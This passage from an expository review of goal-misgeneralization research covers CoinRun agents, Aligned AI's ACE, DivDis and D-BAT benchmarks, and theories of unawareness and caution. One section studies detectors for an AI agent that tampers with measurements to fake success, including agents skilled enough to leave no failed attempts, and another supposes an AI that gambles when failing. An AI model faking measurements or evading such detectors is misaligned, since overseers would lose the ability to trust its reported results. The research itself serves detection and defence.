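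A little variety in training helped a great deal, as Shah and colleagues also found. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would reach it by accident. Even the agent whose training coins had never moved reached the coin more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

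Similar failures appeared in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The second case is ambiguous even for people, because "yellow thing" and "line" are both reasonable readings of the training reward.

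### Faces, captions and coloured bars

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded Aligned AI in Oxford. The company was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman based an early demonstration on an apocryphal story about a vision system that was supposed to recognize camouflaged tanks but learned something else. A reader asked for technical details because he didn't know what to take from the post without them, and was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper.

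Aligned AI's first public benchmark was more informative. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) turned Armstrong's example of smiling people with "happy" written on the picture into a test called HappyFaces. In the labelled pictures, the caption always matches the expression. The unlabelled pictures include mismatches, and an algorithm has to learn one classifier for expressions and another for captions. The final test contains equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and caption. Two classifiers that both read the caption would already average 75 per cent, because one would always be right and the other half the time.

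Aligned AI set two targets. The first was to get both classifiers above 90 per cent accuracy at the lowest possible mix rate. The company's own method, then unpublished, reached 92.5 per cent when a tenth of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. The second target was a high average score over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent, and the same method scored 0.903 out of 1.

A commenter doubted that the benchmark had much to do with unfamiliar situations. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, find the two that also occur in the labelled data, and build both classifiers from there. The commenter didn't expect this simple method to win, but thought it showed that the task was really clustering. Preparing a system for every way its concepts might split would then require many more than two classifiers. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy model of something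 engineers could add to a system already in use, to detect and correct unexpected splintering. That is a reasonable purpose, but the benchmark tests only the correction, because its designers chose the two features and told the participants that there were two.

In another of the company's tests, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. A neural network can detect a coloured bar much more easily than a smile, so the test checked whether ACE could find the harder feature when the easier one explained all the labels. Armstrong reported that ACE separated the expressions from the colours.

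DivDis had trouble with a harder feature, age, in a challenge that the French group EffiSciences based on HappyFaces. In *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), pictures of faces carried the caption "old" or "young". The captions matched the faces in all 20,000 labelled pictures but in only half of about 70,000 unlabelled ones. DivDis classified hair colour correctly 97 per cent of the time in a practice version, but after training on a subset of the main dataset it classified age correctly only 64 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given about 50. DivDis works best at the mix rate used, so the mix rate can't explain the low score.

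### ACE learns to get the coin

In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun instead of pictures. They first reproduced the original failure by training a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then testing it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. For comparison, they tested a baseline that always moved right and chose at random whether to jump.

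The ACE agent had the same kind of training as the standard agent, followed by four more steps:

1. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One favoured reaching the right-hand end, and the other favoured getting the coin.
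3. A person chose between the candidates by looking at one picture for each.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The "prudent" agent skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates. All four agents played 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Extra information from the new levels | Coins collected | Points above baseline |
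|---|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | Unlabelled images | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | Unlabelled images and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, based on the two agents' margins over the baseline (16.20 points and 3.63). The success rate itself rose by about a fifth, and the share of coins missed fell from 41 per cent to 28.

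The prudent agent achieved its score without being told which candidate goal was right. It may have done worse than the ACE agent because the two goals interfere with each other. In the version of the game that Langosco and colleagues describe, taking the coin ends the level. To get credit for both goals, an agent has to run to the right-hand end first and then come back for the coin, with more chances of being killed on the way.

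The agents' behaviour on particular levels is better evidence that ACE changed the goal. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin and reached the wall. The standard agent kept jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another, the coin lay just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed at the far left, but the ACE agent went straight to the coin and won before the monsters got near. The ACE agent's behaviour in both levels is hard to explain except as coin-seeking, although two selected levels cannot show how common this was.

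### Was goal misgeneralization solved?

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (Armstrong et al., 2023) used 50,000 test levels, so luck in the choice of levels would change a score by only a few tenths of a point. The differences between these particular agents are therefore real. But the paper gives a single score for each agent, with no spread over repeated training runs, and another run of the same method might have done noticeably better or worse.

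They also don't report how many coins a comparable agent would collect if it had learned the right goal from the start. Langosco and colleagues had already trained agents with randomly placed coins, so this was feasible. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the ACE agent missed 28 per cent of the coins because it still ran past them or because it was killed or got stuck. If an agent with the right goal could collect 75 per cent, ACE closed most of the gap between the standard agent and that one, but if it could collect 95 per cent, ACE closed only about a third.

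The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven. The ACE agent trained on the new kind of level for another 100,000 time steps. That is far fewer than 200 million, but it was the agent's only practice with coins in unusual places. Armstrong and colleagues could have given a second standard agent the same practice with "go right" as its reward. They could also have told an agent which moments in the 50 exploratory levels deserved a reward, to test how much a few labels achieve without ACE.

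ACE received no reward information from the new levels, but it did need access to them in advance. Langosco and colleagues' agents first saw the new levels during the test. A system that has to act correctly the first time it sees a misplaced coin faces a harder problem. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023), Armstrong said that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company eventually wanted to need none.

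In the experiment, a person chose between the two goals, although Kahn, reporting for *Fortune*, described ACE as testing which of its hypotheses better accounts for the new data. Unlabelled levels cannot show whether the coin or the right-hand end matters, because both goals make sense in all of them. The person's choice supplied only one bit of information, which was enough because the correct goal was one of the two candidates and the pictures made the difference obvious. Langosco and colleagues had found signs of a third possible goal, reaching the wall, and two pictures cannot represent all three.

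The result was hard to check mainly because ACE was proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues described the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it worked, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment from the paper. The result is still worthwhile, because an agent with an ambiguous reward learned to pursue the intended goal more often, with no further rewards and one human answer. Their conclusion is more modest than their title, and they describe success in one environment as "a good start". To justify the word "solving" in the title, they would have needed at least a comparison with the best achievable score, and preferably a second game.

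The announcement nevertheless helped the company present itself as the owner of a breakthrough. Kahn reported that it had just raised $730,000 from investors at a valuation of $24 million and had applied for a patent on ACE. A press release reprinted in Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts* mentions other work, including a filter for malicious prompts to ChatGPT and EquitAI, which makes language models produce text without gender bias and won a CogX prize in September 2023. EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* credits Gorman with co-developing ACE, EquitAI and a third method, ClassifAI. The company was still active on the UK register in 2024. In 2025 it partly funded the paper by Daniels and colleagues, which lists Armstrong and Gorman as employees of the company and describes ACE as "patent pending".

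### When the new data are wrong for the method

DivDis and D-BAT had public code, so other researchers could test them. Harold Benoit, Liangze Jiang and colleagues did this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They assumed that someone would always choose the best learned classifier, so they measured only whether the learned classifiers included a good one.

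They first found that accuracy depends on the mix rate, which is how often two features indicate different labels in the unlabelled data. On pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, D-BAT did best when the digit and the vehicle always indicated different labels, and DivDis did best when they did so half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither adding classifiers nor changing the weight of the disagreement penalty made up for the loss.

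In a toy task, the intended rule separates points on the left of a square from points on the right, and a misleading rule separates top from bottom. If the two rules disagree about every new point, D-BAT finds the intended one. A version of DivDis that learns its classifiers one at a time instead finds a diagonal line halfway between the two, because it trains the second classifier to agree with the first on half of the points.

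The choice of neural network mattered almost as much. Benoit and colleagues tried networks with different designs and different earlier training on two datasets, a version of Waterbirds and Office-Home. In this version of Waterbirds, bird and background always matched in training. In Office-Home, a system learns to recognize household objects from product photographs and clip art and is then tested on ordinary photographs. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image recognition, was a poor predictor of which networks would do well.

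Learning more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement, although in principle it should make it more likely that one of them is right. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was 57.1 per cent whether it learned two, three, four or five classifiers. DivDis scored between 48 and 52 per cent, with no upward trend, and did worse with much larger numbers of classifiers, such as 64.

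They also proved that diversity guarantees very little by itself. For 1,000 new pictures with two possible labels, there can be 1,999 classifiers that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the new pictures, and are each correct on at most half of them. Diversification works only if the network already tends towards sensible rules, so it depends on the same bias towards certain features that created the problem.

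Which network performs better can depend on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training pictures fixed and built two sets of unlabelled pictures for D-BAT. With one set, a simple network scored 89.2 per cent and a ResNet18, a standard image network, scored 56.7. With the other, the simple network scored 55.4 and the ResNet18 scored 77.0. They designed the sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does. They ran the experiment only with D-BAT, and most of their other tests also used pictures rather than text.

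### ACE on six datasets

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets with a complete spurious correlation:

- points on a grid,
- handwritten digits joined to pictures of clothes,
- handwritten digits joined to cars or trucks,
- birds on land or water,
- celebrity portraits, and
- pairs of sentences that either contradict each other or don't, where only the contradictions contain words like "not".

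Each method was trained three times at each of five mix rates from 0.1 to 1. The score measured how well two classifiers recovered the two concepts, with the correct test labels used to decide which classifier went with which concept.

The results mostly matched the paper's theory about when each loss favours the true concepts. With its lower bound at 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With the bound at 0.5, it was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis performed best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a mix rate of 1. ACE also works best within a certain range of mix rates, but users can move that range by changing the bound. Raising the bound gradually during training made the 0.5 setting considerably less harmful at low mix rates.

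D-BAT's poor results may understate what the method can do when experts tune it. Its inventors had found that the penalty for agreement should have a very small weight, between 0.0001 and 0.01. Daniels and colleagues chose the weights without using any labels from the new data, and on five of the six datasets their weights were ten to thirty times the top of that range. This is a fair test of what a user without labels could achieve, since D-BAT offers no good way to choose the weight. Daniels and colleagues also suspect that D-BAT did worse on datasets where neither concept was much simpler than the other, because it relies on the first classifier learning one concept cleanly.

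For ACE, the loss on held-back data predicted accuracy on the true concepts almost perfectly, so a user could compare training runs without knowing the right answers, at least once the bound was set. For the other two methods, the loss predicted accuracy well only when the mix rate suited them. ACE users still have to choose between treating each pattern of disagreement separately and pooling them. This choice had a large effect, and Daniels and colleagues based it on whether each dataset was balanced, which a user may not know.

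### Birds with a few exceptions

They also tested ACE on the original version of Waterbirds, where a few birds on the wrong background give some evidence that the label depends on the bird. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background, so it is low for a classifier that does well only on the common combinations.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
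|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE leads DivDis by 3.2 points in the last column, which is well within the spread of DivDis's results, and Daniels and colleagues call the two comparable. ACE learned the background clearly better, by almost 18 points, although nobody had labelled the backgrounds. This makes little difference to someone who only wants to recognize birds, but it is the more important result for someone who doesn't yet know which concept will matter, because both candidates have to be good.

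The table also shows that ACE's results depend heavily on the lower bound. With the bound at 0.1, ACE did hardly better than ordinary training on the worst group. D-BAT's score on birds rose from 60.2 to 89.6 per cent when the researchers gave its first classifier the background labels. That fits their explanation of its failures, but users of these methods usually lack labels for the second concept.

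### Detecting faked measurements

The test closest to an AI safety problem used language models to detect when an AI agent had tampered with the measurements of an outcome. Engineers have a trusted set of cases in which the measurements are accurate, and an untrusted set in which about a tenth are successful fakes. They want a detector that separates real successes from fake ones.

Daniels and colleagues used two existing sets of such cases, *Diamond in a Vault* and *Generated Stories*. They trained detectors on CodeGen-350M, a small code-writing model, and Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranked a real success above a fake one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and averaged the scores over eight training runs.

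An existing method remained the best on both sets. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize cases where the measurements contradict one another, which suggests that someone tried to tamper and partly failed. The probe scored 0.985 on the first set and 0.961 on the second. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on *Diamond in a Vault*. On *Generated Stories*, ACE scored lower than the probe but much higher than two simpler methods. DivDis also beat the simpler methods but scored lower than ACE.

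ACE had less information than the probe, because it ignored all the measurements in the untrusted cases. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave a failed attempt behind. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the failed attempts. The conditions favoured ACE in one respect, because they set its lower bound at 0.1, the actual share of fakes. They were harder than the picture tests in another respect, because all the untrusted cases were more difficult than the trusted ones, so two classifiers could disagree about a case because it was hard rather than because of tampering.

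### What ACE does and doesn't fix

ACE partly addresses the first of Benoit and colleagues' criticisms. It can work at mix rates where DivDis and D-BAT do badly, but only if the user sets a suitable bound. Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to the bound as a basic limitation, along with the risk of irrelevant disagreements.

They did not address the criticism about networks. All their classifiers for realistic pictures used a ResNet50, and those for text used BERT, an early language model. ACE might or might not show the same 20-point losses with another network. They also trained only two classifiers in every experiment, so they didn't show that ACE would make better use of a third. This gap matters because their loss function explicitly extends to more classifiers, and real labels usually fit more than two concepts.

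### Other ways to separate the concepts

Sometimes nobody has pictures that show one concept without the other. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Luca Scimeca, Alexander Rubinstein and colleagues propose generating them. Their method, DiffDiv, trains a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, on pictures in which the concepts are correlated. At certain stages of its training, the model produces combinations of features that were absent from those pictures. DiffDiv then trains several classifiers to disagree about the generated pictures. The researchers report that this was enough to remove the classifiers' dependence on shortcuts, and that it did as well as earlier methods that needed separately collected pictures.

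DiffDiv answers a practical objection to DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, which is that all three rely on the unlabelled data already containing the informative exceptions. It would have to be adapted to games before it could replace the CoinRun agent's exploration, and choosing between the candidates would still be necessary.

A language model can supply some of the missing judgement. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the maze with the cheese in the top right corner. They paused training two thirds of the way through 75 million time steps and gave GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4's response included the observation that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. They followed its suggestion to scatter the cheese, ran the agent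 in the new mazes, and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of attempts. They built a new reward from its preferences and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

They repeated this with the cheese confined to corner regions of ten different sizes. The agent did better in new mazes for seven of the sizes and about as well as before for the other three. There was no gain when the cheese was always in exactly the same place, which is the complete correlation ACE was designed for. This is probably because the agent went back to mazes where seeking the cheese meant going to the corner, so even a perfect new reward could not have distinguished the two. The ACE agent, by contrast, practised on levels where its two goals conflicted.

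GPT-4 recognized the ambiguity even though it could not do the task well itself. More recent models would presumably recognize it more reliably. But using a language model this way relies on it having learned what people usually mean, whereas ACE tries to derive the candidates from the data.

### Cases the tests left out

The two main papers on ACE don't confirm each other. Daniels and colleagues published a loss for classifiers but did not test it on CoinRun, and Armstrong and colleagues did not publish the version of ACE that produced their 71.70 per cent result on CoinRun. They expected ACE to solve many other standard tests of goal misgeneralization, but reported no results for the maze or for a game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent hoarded keys instead of opening chests.

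Armstrong had proposed a system that would detect for itself when its goal had become ambiguous, but neither group tested one. The researchers knew that there were two concepts, chose new data in which the two no longer coincided, and set the algorithm to look for two. Armstrong also wanted a system to repeat the process each time its model changed, but the CoinRun agent went through only one change.

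The language models in the tampering experiment were far smaller than today's models, and they judged records of behaviour instead of acting. The experiments therefore do not show whether ACE could keep a capable language-model agent pursuing the intended goal, especially one that could influence which new examples it saw or how people answered its questions.

In every experiment, researchers could also score a classifier because they already knew the correct answers, such as which pictures showed a waterbird, who was blond and where the coin was. Neither paper includes a concept whose correct extension people dispute, such as happiness or equality before the law. An accuracy score for such a concept would mean little until people had agreed on the answers.

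## Does choosing between learned concepts count as awareness growth?

The CoinRun agent got its final goal when a person looked at two pictures and chose the coin rather than the right-hand end of the level. If this gave the agent a distinction it lacked before, the economic theory of growing awareness should apply to ACE and similar methods. If the person only told the agent which of two known goals was right, ordinary probability theory is enough.

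### A set of functions chosen in advance

Daniels and colleagues' problem setup favours the second view. They begin with a set of possible inputs, such as all pictures of a certain size, and a set of labels. A concept is a function that gives each input a label. The engineers also choose a family of classifiers, one for each setting of the network's parameters. All of this is in place before the first unlabelled picture arrives.

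"The coin is here" and "this is the right-hand end" are both functions of a game image, and the network could express both from the start. The training labels rule out many other functions but leave these two, and the person's answer rules out one of them. An observer who gave each a probability of one half would now give 1 to the remaining function and 0 to the other, which is ordinary updating.

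Innes and Lascarides (2019) make the same distinction in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*. They observe that most learning methods use data to refine probabilities over a fixed set of hypotheses, whereas an unaware learner needs a set that expands. They exclude even an older method that starts with coarse states and splits those that yield different rewards, because it only refines a state space the learner already had, and ACE would be excluded by the same standard.

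But the argument that a system is already aware of every concept it could express rules out too much. It implies that no program with a fixed input format could ever become aware of anything new. For example, there are 1,024 black-and-white pictures with ten pixels, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. Every concept that anyone could apply to these pictures is one of those ways of sorting, so a program that could express them all would already count as aware of every such concept.

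An example in *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) suggests a better standard. Every proof technique can be described in English, so a mathematician looking for a proof is in principle searching a set of English texts. But she doesn't think of her search that way, and she can be unaware of the technique she needs even though she could read a description of it. She is also unaware of it under Steele and Stefánsson's practical definition, because a technique she hasn't thought of can't yet influence her decisions.

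### What the network had separated

By the practical standard, the original CoinRun agent may well have been unaware of the difference between its two possible goals, since its critic seemed to ignore visible coins. But the network might have detected the coin without using it. An engineer could check by training a probe to read the coin's position from the network's internal activity, before and after ACE. The network gained the distinction from ACE if the probe worked only afterwards, but if it also worked beforehand, ACE only attached a goal to a distinction the network already had.

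ACE amplifies disagreements that the heads already have, so it needs some trace of the distinction to begin with, but that trace is not yet a concept. Suppose one head assigns a 52 per cent chance that a picture of a camel on grass shows a cow, and the other assigns 49 per cent. Neither head has separated animals from backgrounds, and further training could still lead them to disagree about blur instead.

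So diversification, the stage that produces the candidates, can count as awareness growth in the practical sense, but disambiguation can't, because both candidates are already known by the time anyone chooses between them. Even for diversification, reverse Bayesianism offers little help, because it doesn't determine how likely each candidate is to be the intended one.

### What the supervisor had thought of

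The other argument for awareness growth concerns the human supervisor. A doctor who labels chest X-rays for collapsed lungs knows what a drain is, but it may never have occurred to her that her labels also fit "has a drain". If she learns this from heat maps of two classifiers, she becomes aware of a new possibility. But that possibility is about the classifier, and her values stay the same, since she still wants to find collapsed lungs.

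Choosing between learned concepts would count as outcome refinement if the supervisor had never separated two things she cared about. Suppose someone from an honour culture labelled people as honourable, and an algorithm produced one classifier for reputation and another for integrity. She would gain a distinction between outcomes and would have to decide what each was worth, so her choice would partly create the preference it was supposed to reveal. The experiments with ACE contain no such case, because the researchers chose both concepts beforehand.

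The argument from the supervisor is therefore the stronger of the two, but it applies to her and not to the algorithm.

### Learners that discover actions and variables

Other researchers have designed agents that start out unaware of some possibilities. Most use a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action.

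In work first published in 2010, Halpern, Rong and Saxena add an "explore" action that may reveal an action the agent didn't know it had. Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds, given that one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. If no single attempt is certain to succeed, the agent can learn to act almost optimally only if the sum D(1) + D(2) + … grows without limit. For example, if D(t) is 1/(t + 1)², the probability that the agent hasn't found the action stays above one half, however long it explores.

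Innes and Lascarides have their agent ask an expert instead. In their medical example, an agent prescribes a drug, and a pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered gene that makes the drug harmful. The agent asks about missing variables when its information is inconsistent. If the expert recommends different treatments for two patients who look identical to the agent, it asks how they differ. If two identical-looking cases bring different rewards, it asks what else the reward depends on.

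When the agent learns of a new variable, it has to revise its beliefs about which variables influence which. It roughly preserves the odds between its old hypotheses, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and gives a small share of the probability to versions of them that include the new variable. Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on simulated problems with up to 36 variables. It began with one action variable and one outcome variable, and converged on the best policy over 5,000 trials. It did so faster than an otherwise similar agent that discarded its old beliefs at every discovery, which is some evidence that the economists' rule is useful in practice.

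But this agent asks about its reward when no reward function on its known variables fits the data, whereas a reward splinters when more than one fits. A robot trained on red cubes and blue eggs can explain every reward it has received, so it would have no reason to ask about red eggs. The approach also assumes an expert who is always right. The sequel, *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), extends the approach to sequences of decisions but keeps this assumption.

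### Giving a new state the average value

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that arrives in a state it has no entry for. They describe the scenario as completely untouched in reinforcement learning, which is an overstatement because Halpern, Rong and Saxena had pointed out that an existing algorithm, RMAX, could handle new states if the agent knew its possible actions. RMAX assumes that anything it hasn't tried enough will bring the highest possible reward. Zhu and colleagues instead give a new state the average value of the known states.

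Their agent plays T episodes of H steps each, always starting from the same state. For each step h, it keeps an estimate Q_h(s, a) of the total reward it will collect by the end of the episode if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. When it enters an unknown state u, it uses the average over the N states it knows:

Q_h(u, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Q_h(sᵢ, a).

It picks the action with the highest average, and after the episode it adds u to its list of known states. It also keeps an optimistic value V_h(s) for each state, meant to be at least as high as the true value, and fills in the missing V_h(u) with an average in the same way. After the first visit, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with

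Q_h(u, a) = r_h(u, a) + V_{h+1}(s′),

where r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached next.

Suppose the agent knows three states, with estimates of 2, 4 and 6 for going left and 1, 3 and 5 for going right. In a new state it assumes the averages, 4 for left and 3 for right, so it goes left. If it receives a reward of 0.5 and reaches a state with an optimistic value of 2, its estimate for left becomes 2.5, and the average no longer affects that estimate. The estimate for right stays at 3, plus a large bonus that encourages the agent to try it.

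The method depends on what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, which says that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state. They compare the agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet, since most places it could reach are worse than home. Under this condition, the average is an optimistic enough estimate for unknown states that the agent doesn't overlook a good one. They show that this guarantee could fail if the agent used any fixed fraction of the average instead.

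The condition is more demanding than it looks, because it has to keep holding as the agent makes discoveries. Suppose the known states are worth 6 and 4, and two unknown ones are worth 3 and 4.8. Both are below the known states' average of 5. But when the agent discovers the state worth 3, that average falls to about 4.3, so the remaining unknown state, at 4.8, is now above average.

Regret is the total reward the agent loses, over all episodes, compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Zhu and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most of the order of

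√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The algorithm they adapted, which knows all the states in advance, has the same bound without the last term. They say that their bound matches the best existing ones, but the last term is √(HS/A) times the first, so it is no larger only if there are at least H times as many actions as states. With 10 steps, 200 states and 4 actions, it is about 22 times larger.

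The proof also assumes that every action in every state has some chance of leading to every other state. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps each and a total failure probability of 3 per cent, that chance must be at least about 0.46 per cent. The agent then very probably meets any given state within the first 100 episodes. The assumption rules out traps and irreversible mistakes, which are the main reason to worry about an AI system in unfamiliar surroundings.

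None of this is value splintering, because the environment supplies the true reward. Zhu and colleagues' agent doesn't know what a new state is worth, but it can find out by going there. A robot that encounters its first red egg can't learn by trying things unless an engineer is there to reward the right choice. The CoinRun agent couldn't learn that way either when it explored the new levels, because it received no rewards there.

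The averaging rule also ignores the new state's features. If red cubes are worth 1 and blue eggs 0, the rule gives a red egg 0.5, which is also the average of the values it would get from the rewards "count red objects" and "count cubes". But the rule gives a green sphere 0.5 too, although both of those rewards would give it 0. Concept extrapolation depends on resemblances between old and new cases, such as a shared color or shape, and an agent that treats its states as a list of items without features can't use them.

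### Surprises and false beliefs that last

An agent may also misunderstand how its actions work. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give their agent a set of causal models. Each model consists of variables and equations that determine the value of some variables from others. The agent acts by setting certain variables, and then observes others. After an observation o, she updates her probability μ for each model M by

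μ(M | o) = μ(M) π(M, o) / Σ μ(M′) π(M′, o),

where π(M, o) is the probability that M would produce o, and the sum runs over all the models she believes possible.

If none of these models could have produced o, the formula divides zero by zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø therefore give the agent a backup set of beliefs for every possible observation, including those she considers impossible. They treat the backups as a modeller's description of how she would react, not as beliefs she consciously holds. This keeps the theory consistent, but the modeller has to supply the new ideas the agent adopts.

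In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India is deciding whether to offer a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt snakes and hasn't considered that they might breed them. In his model, the bounty has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has −2, so he offers the bounty. People breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the actual utility is −5. His model can't explain the increase in snakes, so he abandons the model and withdraws the bounty.

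The other example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. In their model, a day with the ritual has a utility of 9 and a day without it has 0. They never skip the ritual, so they never see the sun rise without it, and they keep their false belief.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is the best one according to her beliefs and its results don't change those beliefs. If chance plays no part and her backup beliefs cover the true model, she always ends up in a steady state, though her beliefs there may not be true. If chance plays a part, she may never reach one. Suppose she is choosing between two levers that each pay out half the time, and she believes that one of them pays out three quarters of the time but doesn't know which. Whichever lever she pulls, its results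 eventually persuade her that the other is better. No single result is impossible under either hypothesis, so she never rules one out and keeps switching levers forever.

The ritual resembles a complete spurious correlation, since prayer and sunrise always coincide in the tribe's experience. But the tribe could break the correlation by skipping the prayer one morning, and would notice if the sun rose anyway. A CoinRun agent whose training levels all have the coin at the right-hand end can't do anything comparable, because it can't move the coin. And if it runs past a coin without receiving any reward signal, it learns nothing about its mistake.

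### Could a guess about surprise make an AI cautious?

So far the agent has been certain that one of the models she believes in is true. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø also consider an agent who suspects that she has missed something. She values an action a at

ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) W(a).

W(a) is the value she expects from action a and her later choices if nothing inexplicable happens. ξ(a) is her probability that the action will lead to something she can't explain, and v* is her guess at the value of such a surprise. The idea comes from Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness*, in which an agent who fears the unknown acts prudently and one who finds it exciting acts boldly.

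An engineer might hope to make an AI system cautious by choosing a low v*. Suppose a familiar action has a 1 per cent chance of a surprise and a new one has a 20 per cent chance.

| W (familiar, new) | v* | Value of familiar action | Value of new action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 | 10 | 10 | 11.6 | New |
| 10, 12 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.6 | Familiar |
| −10, −12 | 0 | −9.9 | −9.6 | New |

With v* at 0, the system avoids surprises when its prospects are good, but when they are bad it chooses the new action even though it expects that action to be worse. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø note that novelty becomes attractive only when the known options are poor. That seems reasonable for a person with little to lose, but it is worrying in an AI system, which might gamble whenever it was failing at its task.

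The engineer could set v* below the value of every known option, so that the system never seeks surprises. But then it would also avoid discoveries that could correct its mistakes. For example, suppose the tribe's members value each day at 90 per cent of the day before, so that performing the ritual forever is worth 90 to them. If they thought that skipping it once had a one in ten chance of teaching them something unforeseen, they would skip it only if v* was above 171, nearly twice the value of the ritual. Otherwise they would keep performing it and never find out that the sun rises by itself.

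A single v* also gives all surprises the same value. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, objects that someone may expect pleasant surprises from AI in radiology and unpleasant ones from AI in warfare. In her theory, the value of the unknown can differ between actions. This is more realistic, but the engineer would then have to guess a separate value for each kind of action, with no experience of the surprises.

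*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a different rule, which doesn't require a guess about what surprises are worth. The paper describes an idealized agent that can be made pessimistic enough that, with a probability as high as its designers like, it never causes an event of a given type that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to define which events are bad, and the agent still does at least as well as a human mentor. But the agent is practical only for very simple sets of models, and it avoids unprecedented events even when they would be harmless.

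For splintering, the main difficulty is that surprise and ambiguity differ. If a robot fully expects to find red eggs, its ξ for picking one up could be zero even though their value is ambiguous, so v* would have no effect, however low the engineer set it. The robot might also be surprised by a red cube floating in the air when it is still clear that it should collect the cube. Disagreement between learned candidates, such as the two that ACE produces, is a better signal of ambiguity in the case of the eggs. That signal would fail if every candidate had overlooked the same possibility, but a low v* could still make the system hesitate if it had some reason to think a surprise was likely.
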